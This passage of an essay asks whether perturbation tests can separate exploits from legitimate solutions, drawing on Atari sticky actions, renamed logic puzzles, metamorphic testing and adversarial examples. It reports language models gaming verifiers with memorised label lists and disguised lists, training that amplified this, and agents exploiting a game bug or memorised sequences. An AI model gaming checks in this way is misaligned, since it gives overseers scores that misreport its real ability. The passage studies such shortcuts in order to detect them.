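The best-documented change of timing comes from Atari games. Researchers run these games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a software platform built on an Atari 2600 emulator. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of randomness, and that in the original platform the same sequence of actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without looking at the screen.

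Some of the researchers had written an algorithm, the Brute, to do just this. It keeps a tree of all the sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues' remedy is sticky actions. At each time step, the environment has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of executing the new one. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay, but one that replays a memorised sequence doesn't adjust. If the sequence changes action ten times, the chance that all ten changes take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With twenty changes, it is about 0.3%.

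In the experiment, the Brute played five games with and without sticky actions, and its results were compared with those of DQN, a neural network that learns from screen images which actions are valuable.

| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
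| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. A third algorithm, which also learned from the screen, lost up to 19%. Machado and colleagues measured each algorithm's performance with sticky actions at the end of training that had also used them. The experiment therefore compared ways of learning, whereas an invariance test would disturb a finished behaviour. A fixed sequence of actions would presumably do even worse than an algorithm that had a chance to adapt.

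Some researchers instead added randomness by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway, and that algorithms like the Brute still do well because everything after the start remains predictable. So a memorising agent might pass a test that uses random starts but fail one that uses sticky actions.

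Machado and colleagues required that the change should not make existing tasks harder for algorithms that do not rely on determinism. Checking a test against known cases is a sensible way to calibrate it, but they first had to decide that memorising was the fault the test should detect. Their reason was that in "most problems of interest" nobody can repeat an exact sequence of states and actions, so an agent has to respond to what it sees. They wanted the platform to measure general competence, and memorisation does not carry over to other problems.

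Later results suggest that sticky actions make the games somewhat harder for everyone. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for reinforcement learning, reports that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a stronger algorithm, although Rainbow stayed ahead. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) defends the change by comparing it to human imprecision. People hold a button a little too long or press it a little late, and since Atari's programmers made the games for people, the games generally remain solvable. *First return, then explore* (2020), on the same algorithm, adds that agents should still be able to reach scores competitive with human players. This is a good argument, but it depends on the designers having intended the games for people.

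Suppose instead that a contest asks for the shortest list of button presses that finishes a game on the original console, and its rules state that the console executes every press as soon as it receives it. An entrant who submits a memorised sequence has done what the organisers asked. If a tester adds sticky actions with the same probability of 0.25, the sequence will probably fail, but the tester has changed how the console behaves. Determinism is essential to the contest, and its rules match the actual hardware better than the researchers' test does.

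Researchers have had a similar disagreement about real agents. Ecoffet and colleagues' algorithm, Go-Explore, explores a predictable version of a game by returning to promising positions it has saved. It then trains a neural network to repeat the best results under sticky actions and random starts. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game where rewards are rare, it averaged 43,763 points without any specific knowledge of the game, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier algorithms. The final agent coped with the randomness, but some researchers questioned whether the algorithm should have been allowed to save and restore positions during training. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that this depends on the problem. A team with a good simulator may want only a reliable robot at the end, however it was trained, while a team that has to train its robot in the real world cannot save and restore positions.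 They propose separate benchmarks for these two kinds of problem.

Ecoffet and colleagues also found an exploit in Montezuma's Revenge that they did not rely on a timing test to rule out. The player normally reaches a treasure room and moves on to the next level after a while. A particular sequence of actions triggers a bug that keeps the player in the room indefinitely, collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the highest-scoring sequence used the bug. Because they knew that the player was supposed to leave the room, they removed those sequences before training the final agent so that the bug would not inflate its score.

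### Test inputs and the lengths of the months

The simplest exploit in programming is to write down the answers to the tests. Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a program that squares whole numbers, and gives it the numbers from 1 to 12 as visible tests. The model writes a program that looks up the answer in a table of the twelve squares, from 1 to 144, and the program passes. When the tester tries 13, the program can't return 169 because the table has no entry for it.

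Suppose the programmer asks for the number of days in each month of a non-leap year, with the months numbered from 1 to 12. The model again writes a table with twelve entries, this time 31, 28, 31 and so on. When the tester tries 13, this program has nothing to return either. But the program is correct, because there is no thirteenth month, and most programmers would write it the same way.

A lookup table is therefore not always a hack. A program can calculate the lengths of the months with arithmetic and a special case for February, but that code is harder to read than a table and no more correct. A table of squares, by contrast, is wrong because it can hold only some of the infinitely many squares. But if the visible tests had covered only January to June and the program contained only those six answers, testing it on July would have been a fair way to catch it.

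Month 13 changes the task because the request does not determine what should happen. A program might stop with an error, return zero or wrap round to January, and a tester who insists on one of these is adding a requirement. The same problem arises when hidden tests check for details that nobody stated. Month 13 is a fair input for an Ethiopian calendar program, however, because that calendar has a thirteenth month of five or six days, which the program should include.

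### Whether a rule could separate the pairs

The tester makes the same change in both cases of each pair, whether by raising the friction, moving the camera, repeating an action or entering the number 13. With the robot, the hand and the Atari sequence, the behaviour is also the same. Any rule based only on the behaviour, the setting and the change must therefore give the same verdict on the walking task as on the frozen lake, and the same verdict on the grasp as on the film shot. Even a sophisticated rule of this kind will be wrong about one case in each of these pairs.

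The two programs need a slightly different argument because the numbers in their tables differ. One table contains perfect squares, but it could also be complete, since someone might want only the first twelve for a printed multiplication chart. A rule that classified the table as unfinished because of its pattern would then be wrong.

Measurement cannot settle which details are incidental. A sensor can establish whether the robot hand is touching the ball, but contact is decisive for a grasp and irrelevant to the film shot. In the Atari case, the original console was deterministic, which favours the memorising agent. Machado and colleagues had a good reason to depart from that determinism, but the reason could not have come from facts about the console.

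An objector could reply that real tasks never differ in purpose alone, since the lake engineer's brief would have mentioned ice and the film-maker would have a storyboard. That is true, and a rule based on such documents could separate the pairs without anyone being asked what they privately wanted. The rule would still use a declared purpose, though often a very short one. The word "grasp" is enough to establish that the hand must hold the ball and that the evaluators' camera may move. The word "walk" gives a tester much less help in choosing a range of friction, since people walk on both concrete and ice.

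## Changes that preserve the formal structure of the task

Changes to a floor are hard to classify partly because nobody can write down everything about a floor that matters to a robot. Logic puzzles are easier because their facts, rules and scoring consist entirely of symbols. A tester can therefore say exactly when two puzzles are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one renaming turns one into the other. This suggests that a tester could choose perturbations without asking what anybody wanted, by allowing exactly the changes that leave the task logically the same.

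### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues used this idea to build isomorphic perturbation testing, the method behind their renamed logic puzzles. They wanted to know whether language models that appear to solve the puzzles have found a general rule or just listed the answers.

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) presented in *SLR*. A program generates each puzzle from a hidden rule. The model receives facts about some trains and their cars, with a label for each train, eastbound or westbound. It then has to write a rule in the programming language Prolog that makes every eastbound train eastbound and no westbound train eastbound. The simplest example has two trains:

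- train0 has one car, car0, which is red, and train0 is eastbound.
- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue, and train1 is westbound.

The intended answer is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But a model could also write

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

This answer only repeats the labels, and it would be no help with a third train.

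The program that scores the answers, called a verifier, can check them in two ways. Extensional verification runs the answer on the original puzzle and checks that every train gets the right label. Both answers pass this check. Isomorphic verification runs the answer on a copy of the puzzle that renames the trains t1 and t2 and the cars c1 and c2 but keeps the names of the colours. The rule still picks out the train with the red car, but the list fails because the copy contains no train0. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

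The model answers only once and never sees the renamed copy. Otherwise, a model that had listed the trains could list them again under their new names.

A failure on the renaming test is much stronger evidence of an exploit than a robot's failure on a rougher floor. A correct rule that mentions no train or car by name cannot fail after the renaming, because it gives t1 the same label it gave that train under the name train0. A legitimate strategy therefore has zero probability of failing, so by Bayes' rule a single failure shows that the strategy is not legitimate. This holds only if legitimate answers never name a train or a car.

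### What the test found

Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 puzzles, 50 at each of 20 levels of complexity. They were mainly interested in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers during training and rewards those that pass. The eight models without this kind of training produced no shortcuts. The others produced 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20.

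The number of shortcuts also rose with the amount of computation a model could use before answering. GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Its accuracy on the hardest five levels rose too, from 8% to 44%, so the extra computation led to more genuine rules as well as more shortcuts.

Some of the shortcuts were plain lists, while others looked like rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it contains any of several named cars. This has the form of a general rule but works only for the trains in the puzzle.

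The small model GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. On the hardest five levels, it found genuine rules for 3% of the 250 puzzles and shortcuts for 184. Extensional verification alone would have given it a score of about 77%, well above the full GPT-5's roughly 50%. The other models' shortcuts also increased with complexity, from a combined total of about 4 in the lower ten levels to 128 in the upper ten.

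The contrast between the two groups of models is not entirely clear-cut. Helff and colleagues could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models. Two models from the openly documented OLMo-3 family were trained with verifiable rewards, yet they produced no shortcuts either. A later version, OLMo-3.1, had more of this training and produced 13 shortcuts.

They therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled the training. They trained two copies of an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps, one with the extensional verifier and the other with the isomorphic one. Throughout both runs, they measured the reward each verifier would give, out of a maximum of 10. In the extensional run, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points. In the isomorphic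 run, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is good evidence that a faulty verifier can teach a model to take shortcuts, at least for one small model on one kind of puzzle. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), some studies find that this training works despite errors in the verifier and that any hacking comes from the original model, while others, including Helff and colleagues' study, find that the training amplifies hacking.

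Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only train puzzles and that the results might not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests models, including the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 21 text games with planted loopholes, and finds that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict what it does in another. So the shortcut counts are poor evidence about how these or other models behave outside the train puzzles.

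### Renaming the colours

The test renames the trains and cars but not the colours. Suppose a tester instead swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the two-train puzzle. Train0 now has a blue car and is still eastbound, and train1 has a red car and is still westbound. The new puzzle is isomorphic to the old one because a one-to-one renaming of the colours turns one into the other.

The intended rule now misclassifies both trains, because it labels train1 as eastbound but not train0, while the list classifies both correctly. A tester who used this renaming would therefore flag the rule as an exploit and clear the list.

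| What the tester renames | "Has a red car" | List of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | passes | passes |
| Trains and cars | passes | fails |
| Colours | fails | passes |
| Trains, cars and colours | fails | fails |

If a tester required answers to stay correct under every structure-preserving renaming, every possible answer to this puzzle would fail, including the intended one. Suppose she swaps train0 with train1, car0 with car1 and red with blue, all at once. The fact that train0 has the red car0 becomes the fact that train1 has the blue car1, and vice versa, so the set of facts stays the same. Only the labels change, because train1 is now the eastbound train. A fixed answer must give the same result whenever the facts are the same, so it cannot be right about both the original puzzle and the renamed one.

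In larger puzzles, some answers survive a change of colours. The sample rules in *SLR* include one that makes a train eastbound if no two of its cars have the same colour, and another that requires a red, short car. Both are legitimate in SLR-Bench, but renaming the colours would break only the second. Renaming colours might suit a researcher who wanted to know whether models can find relations between colours, since she would consider an answer that names one colour as superficial as one that names one train. But a railway dispatcher who needs to know which trains to send east tomorrow would want an answer that lists those trains.

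Renaming the trains and renaming the colours both leave the task's logical structure intact. Helff and colleagues still have a good reason to rename only the trains. In their example, the task is to find a relational pattern "in the train attributes", and a car's colour is an attribute, whereas train0 is only a label. That reason comes from an English phrase that states the purpose of the task.

Other researchers have made a different judgment about which changes a model should handle. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, and renamed the actions and the properties of the blocks. For example, picking up a block became "attack", and being on the table became "planet". GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems but only one of the renamed ones. The paper presents this as evidence of pattern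 matching, on the grounds that reasoning "should be robust to name change".

More recent models depend less on the familiar names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-5 solved 205 planning tasks in their standard form and 152 in an obfuscated form. Whether the remaining gap is a fault depends on what the tasks are for. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) scrambles the names to test whether models can plan from the formal structure alone. By that standard, a model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "unstack" falls short. But someone who wants help stacking real boxes would want the model to understand the word.

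### Translating the behaviour

The colour example is one case of a general dilemma. After renaming part of a task, the tester has to decide whether to rename the behaviour's references to that part too. If she does, every behaviour keeps its score. For example, the list of trains becomes "eastbound(t1). westbound(t2)." and still passes. If she doesn't, any behaviour that relies on a renamed item can fail, whether or not relying on it was cheating.

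The first half of the dilemma can be proved for any task in the form of a decision process, the usual mathematical model in reinforcement learning. The process has finite sets of states s and actions a, a reward R(s, a), and a probability P(t | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state t. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state.

Let f be a one-to-one renaming of the states and g a one-to-one renaming of the actions. The renamed process, marked with a dash, has the same rewards and probabilities under the new names:

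R′(f(s), g(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(t) | f(s), g(a)) = P(t | s, a).

The translated policy makes the same choices under the new names:

π′(g(a) | f(s)) = π(a | s).

Now let Vₙ(s) be the total reward that the original policy can expect over n steps starting from s, and let V′ₙ be the same quantity for the translated policy in the renamed process. With no steps left, both are zero. Suppose that for some n they agree in every state, so that V′ₙ(f(s)) = Vₙ(s). Then for one step more,

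V′ₙ₊₁(f(s)) = Σₐ π′(g(a) | f(s)) × [R′(f(s), g(a)) + Σₜ P′(f(t) | f(s), g(a)) × V′ₙ(f(t))]

= Σₐ π(a | s) × [R(s, a) + Σₜ P(t | s, a) × Vₙ(t)]

= Vₙ₊₁(s).

The first line includes every renamed action and state exactly once because the renamings are one-to-one, and the second line replaces each term with its equal. The two totals agree for zero steps, so they agree for one step, then two, and so on for any number of steps.

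The proof holds for any policy, so it applies to exploits as much as to honest solutions. If a tester mirrored the Coast Runners course and reversed the boat's steering to match, the translated policy would circle in the other direction and hit just as many blocks. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result, which covers continuous states and actions and allows the renaming to merge several states into one. Because the translation preserves every policy's value, it is useful for the paper's goal of helping agents learn faster by treating equivalent situations alike. For the same reason, a tester cannot use the translated task to distinguish between two behaviours that scored the same in the original.

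A policy can fail after a change that preserves the task's formal structure. In CartPole, a standard exercise, an agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) uses CartPole to illustrate symmetry, since the problem is the same in a mirror. Suppose a tester swaps the two controls, so that the "left" command moves the cart right. This only renames the actions, so the new task is isomorphic to the original. But if the tester does not translate the policy to match, each correction moves the cart the wrong way and the pole falls, even if the agent balanced it well before.

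As a compromise, a tester could translate only some of the references. If she renames the trains, cars and colours but updates only the colour words in the answers, the rule passes and the list fails, as Helff and colleagues would want. This is the same test as theirs described differently, since she has replaced the choice of which names to change with a choice of which references to translate.

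She could also show the system the renamed task and let it answer again, as the Blocksworld researchers did. A model that lists trains would list them under their new names, so the exploit would still work. A model that relied on the ordinary meanings of words might fail, although that reliance wouldn't necessarily count as an exploit. Testing for it is worthwhile, but this version would miss the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found.

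Allowing only structure-preserving changes also rules out many of the most useful perturbations. Higher friction changes the probability that a push will move a robot forward, and sticky actions change the probability that a button press will take effect. Both changes alter P, so neither produces an isomorphic task. A tester who followed the criterion strictly could not have used friction to expose the sliding robot or sticky actions to expose the Brute's memorised sequences.

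### The sine function and the oracle problem

Software testers have a well-developed method that resembles the renaming test. It addresses the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour, which Barr, Harman and colleagues describe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. An oracle is whatever provides the correct answer for comparison. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) lists compilers and cryptography as fields that often have no practical oracle.

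Metamorphic testing gets around the problem by comparing a program's outputs with one another. The standard example is the sine function, for which

sin(π − x) = sin(x).

The sines of 28° and 152° are equal because sin(x) = sin(180° − x). If a program returns clearly different values for them, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing that both should be about 0.4695.

Now suppose the program correctly computes cosines. It returns about 0.883 for 28° and −0.883 for 152°, so it fails the same test. The equation reveals a fault only if the program is supposed to compute sines. Passing doesn't prove the program correct either, because a program that returns zero for every angle also satisfies the equation.

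*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) formally defines a metamorphic relation as one that must hold if the program is correct on the inputs in question. A violation therefore shows that the program is incorrect, but someone must already know enough about correctness to choose a relation that follows from it. The review *Metamorphic Testing*, by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, likewise defines the relations as necessary properties of the "target function or algorithm". *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of the 1998 paper that proposed the method, acknowledges that the method needs no oracle but does generally need "problem domain knowledge".

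A computer can search for such relations automatically, but the search then requires some other guide to what is correct. *GenMorph* (2023) searches for relations in the behaviour of an existing program. When the aim is to check that later versions behave the same way, users can assume that the program's present outputs are correct, which is sensible if they already trust the program. In a test for exploits, this would mean assuming that the suspicious behaviour was legitimate and then looking for changes it survives.

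The comparison with software shows that a tester can manage with much less than a full account of what the designer wanted. She can test a sine program without being able to compute sines herself. Similarly, Helff and colleagues need to know only that no acceptable answer depends on the names of the trains and cars. They do not need to know which rule generated a puzzle, or to list all the rules that would solve it.

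### What a formal language can settle in advance

The best defence of structural tests is that designers can state structural properties in a formal task language before anyone has seen an answer. In SLR-Bench, the language gives every item a type. A car's colour, for instance, must be red, blue, green, yellow or white, so it cannot be "short". This rules out many possible changes without any discussion of what the designer intended.

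Formal languages can also restrict the answers. SLR-Bench belongs to inductive logic programming, the study of how to derive general rules from examples. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) explains that systems in this field must restrict the rules they consider, because the search would otherwise be infinite. One common restriction is a mode declaration. According to *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), it specifies the type of each term in a rule and whether the term can be a variable or must be a particular item.

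A designer could therefore declare that rules may name particular colours but not particular trains or cars. That choice would determine the set of perturbations, which would rename everything that a rule may not name.

The instructions in SLR-Bench partly do this by asking for a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body.", which excludes a plain list of trains but allows GPT-5's disguised list of cars. The scoring was more permissive. *SLR* counts any hypothesis as correct if it gives the right labels for the examples, and presents this as an advantage because many differently worded rules can be right. By that standard, the lists were correct answers. Only the later test enforced a requirement that the earlier verifier had left out.

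A tester would struggle to recover this requirement from the grammar alone. The grammar defines both a car's name and its position in the train as a string of digits. But one sample rule checks for neighbouring cars of the same colour by adding one to a position or subtracting one from it, so arbitrarily renumbering the positions would break the rule. A structural test can exclude that renumbering if arithmetic counts as part of the language, since a structure-preserving change must then respect it. This argument doesn't extend to the colours, because any reshuffling of the five colours leaves the list of permitted colours unchanged and disturbs no arithmetic. To keep the colours fixed, the designer has to declare that an answer may refer to them.

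The designer would be deciding what counts as an answer, so her intent would still enter the test, but only as a stated purpose. One statement would cover all of the roughly 19,000 puzzles in the benchmark.

Even a precise declaration can miss an answer that the designer would reject. Suppose a puzzle has ten eastbound trains, and a model answers with a full description of each one, saying that a train is eastbound if its first car is red and short with a railing and its second car is white and long, or if its first car is blue, and so on. If no westbound train fits any of the ten descriptions, the answer gives every label correctly. It is as much a list as the one that began with train0, and the benchmark's instruction to look for the shortest correct rule counts against it. But it passes isomorphic verification because it names no train or car, so renaming them has no effect on it.

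## Changes chosen by similarity: small distances and natural categories

Higher friction and sticky actions change how a task works, so a tester who allows only structure-preserving changes cannot use them. She could instead allow any change that keeps the situation similar. Making a floor slightly rougher seems to leave a robot with the same task, while replacing the floor with ice may not. If she could measure similarity, she could set a limit and accept every variant within it, without asking what the designer wanted.

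### Distances between floors

Suppose the floor's coefficient of friction is 0.4 and the tester allows values within 50% of it, from 0.2 to 0.6. A colleague who thinks in ratios might instead allow values within a factor of 1.5, which keeps the upper limit at 0.6 but raises the lower limit to 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. The invented slider and walker each scored 62.5% on the first range, but on the second the slider scores 55% and the walker 75%. With a pass mark of 70%, the walker would fail the first test and pass the second.

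The range also depends on which quantity the tester measures. A block that slides onto the floor at speed v stops after a distance

d = v² / (2μg),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second and a friction of 0.4, the distance is about 0.51 metres. If the tester lets the stopping distance vary by 50%, she accepts distances from about 0.25 to 0.76 metres, which correspond to friction from 0.8 down to 0.27. The stopping distance describes the floor as well as the coefficient does, and physics gives no reason to prefer either.

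The ratio rule does better here because it gives the same range of floors for both quantities. But if the tester measures the tilt angle at which the block starts to slide, multiplying or dividing that angle by up to 1.5 gives friction from about 0.26 to 0.64.

Comparing changes to different things is harder still. A simulator calculates motion in short jumps called time steps. Suppose one variant raises the friction from 0.4 to 0.5 and another lengthens the time step from 0.002 to 0.004 seconds. With time in seconds, the change to the time step is 50 times smaller than the change to the friction. With time in milliseconds, it is 20 times larger. To combine the two in a single distance, the tester needs a formula such as

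distance = √((change in friction / a)² + (change in time step / b)²),

in which a and b fix how much of each change counts as one unit. Percentages would remove the units, but only by assuming that doubling the friction matters exactly as much as doubling the time step. She could choose a and b according to how much each detail matters to the task, but then she would have to understand the task first.

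### Small changes to images

Images are a more promising case, because every pixel is measured in the same unit of brightness. Researchers have studied small changes to images closely since the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In an example from the philosopher Buckner's *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), a neural network recognises a panda but labels it a gibbon after a change to the image that people can't see.

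In the usual definition, a classifier f labels an image x correctly, and the attacker looks for an altered image x* such that

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Several norms are in common use, and they can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Take an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1:

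| Change | Pixels changed | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance | Largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels go from black to white | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning 20 pixels white is the smaller change if the tester counts pixels or adds up the changes, but the larger one by the other two measures.

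Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, call the norm and the size limit "two somewhat arbitrary choices". They avoid choosing a limit by plotting a classifier's error rate at every possible limit. If the classifier separates its classes with a flat boundary, changing the norm only stretches the plotted curve. If the boundary is curved, the plot can also change shape. In one of their examples, every test point fails at the same straight-line distance, but under another norm the points fail at different distances. Göpfert and colleagues conclude that researchers need a problem definition that specifies what kind of perturbation a model should withstand.

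### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the set of allowed changes into their definition of what a classifier can learn. Suppose each image x has a label y, which is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f assigns a number to each image, scaled so that the numbers have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For some positive number ρ, the feature is ρ-useful if

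E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is γ-robustly useful, for some positive γ, if

E[lowest value of y × f(x + δ) for any δ in Δ(x)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is a change to the image and Δ(x) is "some specified set of valid perturbations". A robust feature must still point to the right label, on average, after the most damaging change in that set. Ilyas and colleagues call a useful feature non-robust if it does not meet this condition.

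For example, suppose a feature is 1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and the data contain equal numbers of each. If the allowed changes can shift the feature by up to 0.4, the lowest value of y × f is 0.6 and the feature is robust. If they can shift it by up to 1.2, the lowest value is −0.2 and it is non-robust. Every useful feature is robust when Δ contains no changes, and none is when Δ contains every possible change, because someone could then change any dog image into one for which the feature is negative, and any cat image into one for which it is positive.

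Ilyas and colleagues then showed that non-robust features can be useful. They started with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a target class for each training photograph. They altered the photograph slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to the target class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the photographs now looked badly mislabelled, with obvious dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with the right labels. They repeated the experiment with a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

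| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, the visible features of the training photographs were matched with the wrong class, so a classifier that had learned only those features would have been wrong almost every time. The new classifier must have learned patterns that people do not notice but that also occur in ordinary photographs.

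If the task is to label ordinary photographs correctly, these patterns are as legitimate as ears and tails. Relying on them is a fault only if someone wants images that look alike to people to receive the same label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robustness as "human-specified", and say that the features are non-robust under a "human-selected notion of similarity". In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) deliberately train networks to ignore changes that people also ignore. They present the method as a way to build "user-specified" assumptions into what a network learns.

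Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no useful patterns. He looked for alterations that fooled one classifier while ten similar classifiers still gave the right answer. Under the same limit on the change to each pixel, his alterations fooled the original classifier almost as often as the standard method's did (98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6%), but they fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1%. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his alterations, the new classifier got 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% for the standard alterations.

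Nakkiran also calls the definition of non-robust features "vacuous", because every dataset has some. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, not that all do. A classifier that fails after a small change may therefore depend on a real pattern, or it may have a flaw of its own. A limit on distance also doesn't settle which nearby images to try, since both search methods stayed within the same limit but found different kinds of failure.

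### When a small change alters the right answer

Researchers limit the size of a change because they assume that a small one won't change the right answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that this assumption can be false. In one example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5. A classifier that still answers 3 would pass a robustness test on this image even though its answer is wrong.

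Tramèr and colleagues also tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep giving the original label if no pixel changed by more than 0.4. They altered 100 images within this limit, trying to turn each into another digit, and asked people what they saw. The proof behind the guarantee was correct, but people saw a different digit in many of the altered images. The classifier's answers matched the original labels for 96% of the images but the labels people gave for only 63%. For 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, the classifier agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed at random.

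Lowering the limit would not fully solve this. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch. One has a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other has added random noise. Both are the same straight-line distance from the original, but people can't see the noise. No limit on that distance can allow the noise and exclude the pineapple. The program for the lengths of the months has the same problem, because 11 and 13 are equally close to 12, but there is no month 13.

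A better distance might avoid such cases. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the task if, for every image, all images with the same correct label are closer to it than any image with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task. Suppose someone has an aligned distance and stores one labelled example of each digit. The stored example nearest to any new image has the correct label, so she can classify every image correctly by copying that label. Similarly, a tester with an aligned distance between variants of a task could tell whether any change produced a different task. Constructing that distance would therefore be as hard as making the judgments she wanted it to replace.

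She wouldn't need a perfectly aligned distance if she kept every change below the smallest one that alters the task. But she would need to know roughly how large that change is, and if she stayed well below it to be safe, she would miss many exploits. The sliding robot, for example, would probably keep sliding if the friction rose by a hundredth. Very small changes mainly expose exploits that depend on an exact coincidence, such as a memorised sequence of button presses.

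### How researchers choose the changes now

Recent work still relies on judgment to define a small change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a limit on a norm as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces the norm with a function that can rate the same change differently in different images, so practitioners can specify the robustness a particular task needs.

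Another proposal is to calculate the limit. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) observes that researchers seem to have chosen the sizes of perturbations "arbitrarily for each dataset". Its alternative starts from a target success rate for attacks, which it defines as

η(ε) = 1 − accuracy under attack / ordinary accuracy.

If a classifier is normally right 90% of the time and the target is half its normal accuracy, the researcher increases ε until the accuracy under attack falls to 45%. Somebody still has to choose the target. The method would also not suit a test for exploits, because the tester would decide in advance how often the behaviour fails.

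*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) based its noise limits only on what people could see. Six US election security experts looked at altered images and decided by majority vote how much noise was imperceptible. They accepted a change of up to 16/255 to each pixel, a straight-line distance of up to 2 between the original and altered images, or a change to a single pixel, depending on how the noise was measured.

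Text has no equivalent of brightness, so researchers usually require a change to preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) accepts a change to a question if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to answer it. A language model checks samples of every type of change, and three experts also check the riskiest types, such as typing errors and deleted words. Tran's *perturber* (2026) provides software with 68 text changes and measures how well each preserves meaning. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) alters the style of computer programs using changes suggested by experts and clients, and does not claim that its list is complete. In *SeFaR* (2026), a framework for testing neural networks, an expert can list the features to vary, and AI models then extend the list.

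These methods are more sensible than a limit on pixel changes, but they depend on someone understanding the task. The criterion in *Brittlebench* requires someone to know the right answer before and after the change. For an exam question, this is usually easy and takes much less than a full account of what the examiner wanted. But a robot crossing a floor has no answer key, and the dispute about friction is about which floors it should be able to cross.

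Choosing changes by their results does not help either. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that process both images and text, tried twelve changes and kept five that had little effect on performance, including smaller type and the translation of English instructions into Chinese. This may be reasonable for finding harmless changes, but a tester who did this in an exploit test would discard the changes most likely to expose an exploit.

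### Emeralds and basketballs

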